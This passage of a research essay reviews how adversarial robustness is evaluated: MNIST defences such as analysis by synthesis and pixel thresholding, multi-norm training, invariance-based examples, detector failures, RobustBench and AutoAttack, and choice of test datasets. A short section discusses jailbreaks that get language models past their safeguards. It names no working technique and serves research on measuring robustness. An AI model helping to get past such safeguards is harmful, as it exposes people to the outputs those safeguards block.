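Schott and colleagues argued that MNIST was far from solved. They would consider it solved only when a model had at least 99% standard accuracy and its adversarial examples looked to people as if they could belong to either class. The 2017 network's adversarial examples made little sense to people, and the network also classified unrecognisable noise with high confidence.

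Their alternative, called analysis by synthesis (ABS), trains a separate generative model for each digit, a variational autoencoder, which learns to draw that digit from a short code z. To classify an image x, ABS searches each model for the code whose drawing matches x best, starting from the best of 8,000 random codes and improving it in 50 gradient steps. Leaving out constants, the score for class c is

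$$s_c(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - K(z) \right],$$

where G_c(z) is the drawing, σ sets how closely it has to match, and K(z) is a penalty for unusual codes. The class with the highest score wins. If an adversary moves the image by an ℓ2 length of ε, its distance to any drawing changes by at most ε, so the scores cannot jump. From this Schott and colleagues derived a guaranteed ℓ2 distance for each image, 0.69 on average, assuming that the search finds the best code.

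A second version, Binary ABS, rounds the pixels first. The table gives accuracy within each limit, with the median distance to an adversarial example in brackets. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels changed.

| Network | ℓ0, 12 pixels | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% (9) | 8% (1.1) | 0% (0.08) |
| Ordinary, rounded pixels | 38% (11) | 3% (0.9) | 64% (0.34) |
| ℓ∞-trained, 2017 | 0% (4) | 35% (1.4) | 88% (0.34) |
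| ABS | 78% (22) | 80% (2.3) | 8% (0.23) |
| Binary ABS | 82% (36) | 39% (1.3) | 77% (0.44) |

No model in the table does well against all three kinds of change. Changing four pixels is usually enough to fool the 2017 network, fewer than the ordinary network needs. Rounding helps both the ordinary network and ABS against ℓ0 and ℓ∞ changes but hurts both against ℓ2 changes, as the arithmetic above suggests. An ℓ0 limit counts changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes, so rounding doesn't help the adversary stay within it.

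ABS may be less robust than it appears, because its search step prevents attackers from computing exact gradients. Schott and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to compensate by testing many attacks, including one built specifically for ABS. The method has also performed poorly on photographs, reaching only 54% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images in a preliminary experiment.

### Training against several distances at once

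It may be impossible for a classifier to do well in all the columns. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations in a toy distribution with labels y = ±1. One strong coordinate equals y most of the time. Each of d weak coordinates has mean yη, with η of order 1/√d, and noise of standard deviation 1. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2η can make all the weak coordinates look like the other class, but it barely moves the strong one. An ℓ1 adversary with a limit of 2 can flip the sign of the strong coordinate.

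Now suppose the strong coordinate points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The input could be a +1 example after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 example after the ℓ1 attack, and the two cases have exactly the same distribution. Whatever the classifier answers, it is right in one case and wrong in the other, so

$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty + \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 \le 1.$$

A classifier that always answers +1 already achieves this. The theorem shows only that such a conflict is possible, because MNIST does not follow the theorem's distribution and separate networks do resist each kind of change on MNIST.

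Tramèr and Boneh attacked each MNIST training image under all three distances and trained on the most damaging result. The network again learned thresholds and masked its gradients, and its accuracy was 52.4% when the adversary could choose any of the three. Robustness to ℓ∞ changes was easier to combine with robustness to rotations and shifts. A network trained against both kinds of change reached 83.8%, but an adversary who could mix a partial rotation with a partial ℓ∞ change reduced this to 62.6%.

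*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) merges the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks into one. At every step, the method computes a move for each norm, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and continues from there. The perturbation limits were 0.3 (ℓ∞), 2 (ℓ2) and 10 (ℓ1) on MNIST, and 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1) on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy under | MNIST, trained on ℓ∞ | MNIST, merged attack | CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, merged attack |
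|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 90.3% | 62.7% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| ℓ2 | 13.6% | 67.9% | 57.3% | 64.3% |
| ℓ1 | 4.2% | 65.0% | 16.0% | 53.0% |
| Any of the three | 3.7% | 58.4% | 15.6% | 47.0% |

MNIST's 40-point lead over CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ shrinks to 11 points when the adversary can choose the distance measure. The limits on the two datasets are not equivalent, so the 11 points mean little by themselves. The wider protection lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by nearly 28 points on MNIST and by fewer than 3 on CIFAR-10, and this difference is more informative. We would expect it if much of the MNIST score came from a trick that works only under ℓ∞.

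Single-weight filters are less closely related to masking than the mechanism suggests. Maini and colleagues found them in their ℓ∞-trained network but not in those trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2, and networks with such filters were often vulnerable to gradient-free attacks. But the number of filters did not consistently predict masking, and a network with more of them sometimes resisted these attacks better. The count may be too crude a measure, since three filters were enough to mask the gradients in 2017.

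Later work seems mostly not to have used these MNIST limits. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) proved robustness to all three distances for 70.5% of MNIST test images, up from 38.5% with ℓ∞ training alone, and lost less than 3 percentage points of certified ℓ∞ accuracy. But their ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits were only 1 and 2, so the ℓ1 adversary could turn two black pixels white instead of ten. *S2O* (2026) reports record accuracy against all three distances together, but on CIFAR-10.

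*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), which uses MNIST, limits how fast a network's output can change and labels each image by its nearest learned prototype. Its best model keeps about 81% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 and 43% at 0.4 under a one-step attack, and a gradient attack needs an average ℓ2 change of 2.93 to fool it. These results don't cover an adversary who can choose the distance, and tests with one-step attacks have overestimated robustness before.

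### Judging a defence only by the attack it was built for

Tramèr and Boneh think it somewhat unfair to say that the 2017 network "overfits" to ℓ∞, because it does exactly what its designers trained it to do. Maini and colleagues likewise see no principled reason why a defence should work outside the limits it was trained for. This argument is right about the 2017 result, because Mądry and colleagues reported accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, and that accuracy has held up.

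The ℓ∞ robustness figure is harder to defend in the way people use it. Few real adversaries are bound by an ℓ∞ limit. Researchers use one as a stand-in for "changes that do not alter what the picture shows", but altering four pixels can exceed the limit and rarely changes what the picture shows. Even with a single distance measure, the choice of radius can decide which defence looks best. At 0.3 the 2017 network beats Binary ABS by 11 points, but Schott and colleagues found that a limit of 0.35 would strongly favour Binary ABS. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, report the same instability on CIFAR-10, where changing the ℓ2 radius moved 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

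The reply also fails completely for one kind of error, which occurs *inside* the limit the defence was built for.

### When the digit really changes

A robust network has to give the same answer throughout the allowed region. If the region is large enough to contain a different digit, the network will get that digit wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. If O(x) is the label that people give to x, it is an altered image x′ with

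$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') = f(x), \qquad O(x') \ne O(x).$$

Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 makes it easy to change the digit people see without changing what the network receives. For example, someone can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes in a grey just below 0.5. People see a 4, but rounding removes the added strokes, so the network receives the original 1.

Jacobsen and colleagues automated the search. For each test image, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find a close match, then moved the test image towards it as far as the limit allowed. Forty people labelled the results, which were mixed with unmodified digits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) added a larger limit and 50 test images that one of the researchers altered by hand.

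| Change | Images to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The jump between 0.3 and 0.4 makes sense because a change of 0.3 can fade the original strokes only to 0.7 and brighten new ones only to 0.3, which leaves the original digit much brighter. At 0.4, the original strokes can fade to 0.6 and new ones can reach 0.4, so the two are close in brightness.

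On the images that people relabelled at ε = 0.3, the ℓ∞-trained network and Binary ABS never agreed with the new label, while an ordinary network agreed on 33%. This comparison is weak because 33% is only about seven images, and the ordinary network in the 2019 study agreed on none. Networks trained at different radii give better evidence, because they agreed with people less often as the training radius increased. Even training at 0.2 made a network agree with people less often than an ordinary one on changes of 0.3 or more.

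A proof of robustness does not prevent a network from misclassifying images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's prediction stays the same, even on images where that prediction has become wrong.

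A classifier that always agreed with the human labellers would change its answer somewhere in the allowed region for at least 21% of the images at ε = 0.3. The usual definition of robust accuracy would count each of those images as a failure, so the classifier could score at most 79%, ten points less than the 2017 network. The sample is only 100 images, and Jacobsen and colleagues count 14 relabelled images instead of 21 when they require broad agreement among the labellers, which would raise the ceiling to 86%. Still, networks probably gain some of the last points of robust accuracy on MNIST by ignoring real changes to the digit.

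Standard accuracy does not reveal the problem because MNIST contains few such images. Its digits are centred, cleaned up and nearly binary, so some crude features predict the label better than they should. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an eight, and remains so after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tried to make such shortcuts less useful by rotating and shifting the training images before each attack. The resulting networks matched human labels more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

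## Choosing a dataset for testing robustness

MNIST's near-binary pixels and blank borders can make a defence look better than it is. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published detectors, which flag suspicious images instead of classifying them correctly. An adversary who knew how the detector worked could get past all ten. Several did well on MNIST but badly on CIFAR-10 against an ℓ2 attack designed without considering the detector.

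| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network with an extra "adversarial" class | catches 98.5% | catches 70%, with 40% false alarms |
| Principal components of the pixels | works | finds no difference |
| Kernel density | works | does not work |
| Random dropout | catches 75% | catches 95% |

The principal-component detector expresses an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the dataset to those that vary least. The last patterns had much larger weights in adversarial digits than in real ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly 0 in real MNIST images and often slightly above 0 in attacked ones. An adversary can remove this clue by leaving the border unchanged, and the clue is absent from CIFAR-10 photographs.

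The kernel density detector compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original photographs. The detector made attacks harder on MNIST, where fooling both the network and the detector took an average ℓ2 change of 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice, compared with 2.05 for the network alone. Carlini and Wagner think the detector helps on MNIST because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier work had shown that a similar method resists attacks on that dataset.

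They concluded that nobody should judge a defence on MNIST alone. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test at the time, but expected that testing better defences might require harder datasets such as ImageNet.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a long checklist for testing defences, but no item covers the choice of image dataset. Its sanity checks mention MNIST, where the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so anyone who reports a larger median distance to adversarial examples has made a mistake. The radius has to suit the dataset, because people can often still read an MNIST digit after ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

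The choice of distance also matters. Carlini and colleagues suggest that for tasks with binary features, ℓ0 changes may deserve more attention than ℓ∞ ones. They don't apply this to MNIST, but its pixels are nearly binary, and changing four of them is usually enough to fool the robust network of 2017.

### Fixed rules on RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixes the datasets, radii and attacks so that scores from different papers are comparable. People who propose a defence therefore no longer make most of these choices themselves. The main ℓ∞ leaderboards cover three datasets, not including MNIST. These are the top entries in the tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, where the newest papers are from 2024.

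| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes, same image size) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

RobustBench also has an ℓ2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.5, and leaderboards for everyday corruptions such as fog and blur. Its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables each include an ordinary, undefended network with a robust accuracy of 0%, so Bunzel's statement that RobustBench has no undefended models for comparison is not quite right.

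AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images still classified correctly after the previous ones. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that leads to a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, because a gradient-free attack should find few further errors. One defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and triggered this warning. Croce and colleagues then restarted Square Attack 30 times, and the score fell to 7.4%.

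A defence can enter the benchmark only if its gradients are generally non-zero, it uses no randomness, and it runs no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier more robust. But the rules would also exclude two of the more interesting MNIST defences: rounding pixels, which gives a zero gradient almost everywhere, and analysis by synthesis, which runs an optimisation loop to find the best reconstruction of each image.

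Croce and colleagues add that they know of no defence that relies solely on zero gradients and achieves competitive robustness. That fits the poor results of thresholding on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, though, rounding works so well that every other defence should have to beat it, yet a leaderboard with the same rules would exclude it.

### What MNIST is still good for

MNIST networks are small, so experiments are quick to run, and to repeat after a mistake. Researchers also know the correct result of some tests in advance. At ε = 0.5, for example, an adversary can turn every digit into the same grey square, so if accuracy stays above the level of guessing, something is wrong with the attack.

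Small networks also make proofs of robustness more practical. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where both are possible, but note that checking even a modest network is often computationally intractable. On binarised MNIST, Ding and colleagues proved that the robust error on the test set was at most 3%. Such a proof does not guarantee robustness on images that were not checked.

MNIST is useful for theory because a researcher can see whether a network does what a theoretical model predicts. The link between the Bernoulli model and real networks is based on a first layer with 32 filters, which a person can inspect one by one. That would be much harder in a CIFAR-10 network with hundreds of millions of parameters.

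*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) uses MNIST to isolate a single mechanism. Weightless networks look up patterns of bits in memory tables instead of multiplying inputs by weights, so each pixel must first be converted to one or more bits. The experiments test whether an adversary can exploit the cut-offs used in this conversion. They begin with random changes to the images, then vary the number of bits per pixel in one model or replace only the binarisation step in another, leaving everything else unchanged. The final experiments use attacks that try to push pixels across a cut-off. MNIST suits this controlled comparison, but photographs may well be more vulnerable because they have many more pixels near any cut-off.

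The last argument for MNIST is that it filters out bad defences with little compute, since a defence that fails on easy digits is unlikely to work on photographs. A counterexample would have to fail on MNIST and work on CIFAR-10. Thresholding does the reverse, which shows that success on MNIST does not carry over to CIFAR-10.

Of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested, the dropout detector came closest to working. It switches off random units, classifies the image many times and flags it if the answers vary too much. To evade it, an adversary needed ℓ2 changes 1.8 times as large as without the detector on MNIST, and about five times as large on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 changes had a length of only 1.1 and were still invisible to people, so the detector did not really work on that dataset either.

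Training with the merged attack of Maini and colleagues, which covers several distance measures at once, lowered ℓ∞ accuracy a great deal on MNIST but very little on CIFAR-10. Anyone who screened the method by its ℓ∞ accuracy on MNIST would have rejected a method that works well on photographs.

Using MNIST as a filter can also reject useful methods. The usual MNIST radius is 0.3, much larger than the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, and a defence that fails at the larger radius may still be useful at the smaller one. At 8/255, a few thousand MNIST digits are already enough for nearly perfect robust accuracy, so a method that makes better use of scarce data could barely improve on it. I would therefore reject a defence that collapses on MNIST even at small radii, but not a method that merely brings no improvement there.

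### The limits of CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 images are so small that a strong attack can change what people see in them. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues than on the unmodified versions. Of the 727 images that the study judged invalid, 39% were deceptive, meaning that they clearly showed an object of the wrong class and most human labellers made the same mistake as the network.

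The resulting human ceiling of about 90% does not measure how well people would withstand an attack designed for them, because the attack targeted a network. Low resolution does not fully explain the ceiling either, since other researchers have fooled people with small changes to the larger images in ImageNet. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test, which raises the estimated human average to 96.5%. But an attack on one particular network produced those invalid images, and an attack on another network may spoil different ones.

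CIFAR-10 scores also increasingly depend on images from outside CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists two networks with the same architecture from one 2020 paper. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the one trained with extra images has 65.87%. RobustBench marks the entries that use extra data but ranks them all together. The current record took hundreds of millions of generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, so most groups cannot check whether their ideas would still help at that scale.

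Finally, the main leaderboard covers a single narrow type of attack. Croce and colleagues tested three ℓ∞-trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The networks classified between 22% and 39% of them correctly, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, but the result shows that robustness to attacks may not extend to bad weather. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

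### Larger images and language models

ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, which makes it a better stand-in for practical image recognition. Its best robust accuracy, 59.68%, is not directly comparable with the 73.71% on CIFAR-10, because the ImageNet adversary may change each pixel only half as much. Success on one does not guarantee success on the other. A 2023 network design by Peng and colleagues ranks fourth on CIFAR-10 with 71.07%, while the ImageNet version ranks seventeenth with 48.94%. (The networks above it differ in size and training as well as design.)

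Testing on ImageNet takes a lot of computation, so the standard evaluation uses 5,000 images. The top two entries differ by 0.12 percentage points, or six images. At that sample size, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference is too small to show which model is more robust.

Much of the research on adversarial attacks has since moved to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness there is harder to define, achieve and measure. With images, the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers have to set a limit, ε, on the size of the change. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model past its safeguards, and the harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. There is therefore no natural ε, and an attacker may write anything.

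Attacks are also harder to find. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot adjust it in small steps along a gradient, as PGD does with pixels, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Deciding whether an attack succeeded requires a judgement about harm, which researchers often leave to another language model. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Companies also update their models without notice, which can make a test impossible to repeat. If a model accepts images, an attacker can again adjust pixels along a gradient, but if the model answers in free text, the problem of judging the answer remains.

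Rando and colleagues recommend well-defined sub-problems for scientific work, arguing that a field unable to solve a precise problem has little hope with a vague one. They are answering the objection that researchers have finally turned from toy problems to real ones, which are messy. The history of MNIST supports their argument only in part. Precise limits let researchers find out why the 2017 network was robust, but the reason was thresholding, which is of little use on photographs.

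Rando and colleagues also ask researchers to state whether a paper is about real security or scientific understanding, and ask readers to judge it accordingly. The same distinction helps when choosing a dataset.

### Tests for three kinds of claim

| Claim | Datasets | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| A new theorem about training data | The theorem's own distribution, then MNIST with original, binarised and greyer pixels; CIFAR-10 subsets if the claim extends to photographs | The distance in the theorem |
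| A new training method | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with MNIST for debugging | ℓ∞ at the usual radii, with ℓ2 and ℓ1 reported separately |
| Practical security | Inputs from the real system | Whatever changes a real attacker could make, with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 as a preliminary check |

Suppose a new theorem states that near-binary pixels reduce the number of examples needed for robustness. The first experiment should use the theorem's own distribution, where the best possible error is known. The experimenter should then vary the quantities in the theorem and hold the rest fixed. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) does this for a bound on how much an adversary adds to the complexity of a learning problem, and checks that the increase does not become very large as the network's depth or width or the data's dimension grows.

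To test the theorem about pixels, the experimenter could train networks on nested sets of 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 MNIST digits and report robust accuracy at each size. Half the networks would have a fixed thresholding layer. On the original digits, networks with this layer should need many fewer training examples to reach the same robust accuracy, and the reduction should be smaller on the greyer digits. If the reduction is just as large on both, near-binary pixels are not the explanation.

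Suppose a new training method reaches 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a million generated images, while plain adversarial training without them reaches 57%. The images could account for the entire five-point gap, since extra data added 8.7 points in the 2020 comparison above. The fair control is plain adversarial training with the same architecture, images and number of updates, stopped at its best point on held-out data. The paper should report how many real, unlabelled and generated images it used, and how many real images were used to train the generator. Repeating the comparison with less data would show whether the method still helps when images are scarce.

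Researchers should test both networks against AutoAttack and an attack designed for the new method. With 10,000 test images and accuracies around 60%, each score has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a small lead is convincing only if it holds across several training runs.

If the paper includes MNIST at ε = 0.3, it should also report results for an ordinary network whose input pixels are rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. The attack on this baseline has to get around the gradient masking that rounding causes. Chen and colleagues' best baseline of this kind kept 80.9% accuracy, so a new method with 82% would be very little improvement. Gradient-free attacks under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits can help show whether the method has learned thresholds of its own. Failure against these attacks would not refute a claim about ℓ∞ robustness, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but users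 would want to know about it.

Suppose a bank claims that its software for reading handwritten amounts on cheques is secure against forgers. MNIST digits look much like the bank's data, and thresholding, which rounds each pixel to black or white, could be a sensible defence against someone who makes faint changes to the scanned file. A forger with a pen, however, adds a few fully dark strokes, which thresholding would not remove. The test should therefore use the bank's own cheques and limit the number and length of added strokes rather than the change in brightness. Comparing the full system with a simple one that only rounds the pixels would show how much the rest of the defence contributes.

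The testers should assume that the forger knows how the software works, and should attack the whole process, including the scanner and any human checks. Processing a million genuine cheques without a mistake is not enough to show robustness, because a forger looks for rare failures on purpose. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a billion trials. The bank should also report accuracy on genuine cheques, the number of cheques in the training set and how many people wrote them, because thousands of cheques from a few customers may teach the software little about anyone else's handwriting.

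A robust classifier can't prevent every forgery. If a forger turns a 1 into a 4 so well that people also read it as a 4, then "4" is the correct reading of the image, and the bank has to catch the fraud some other way.
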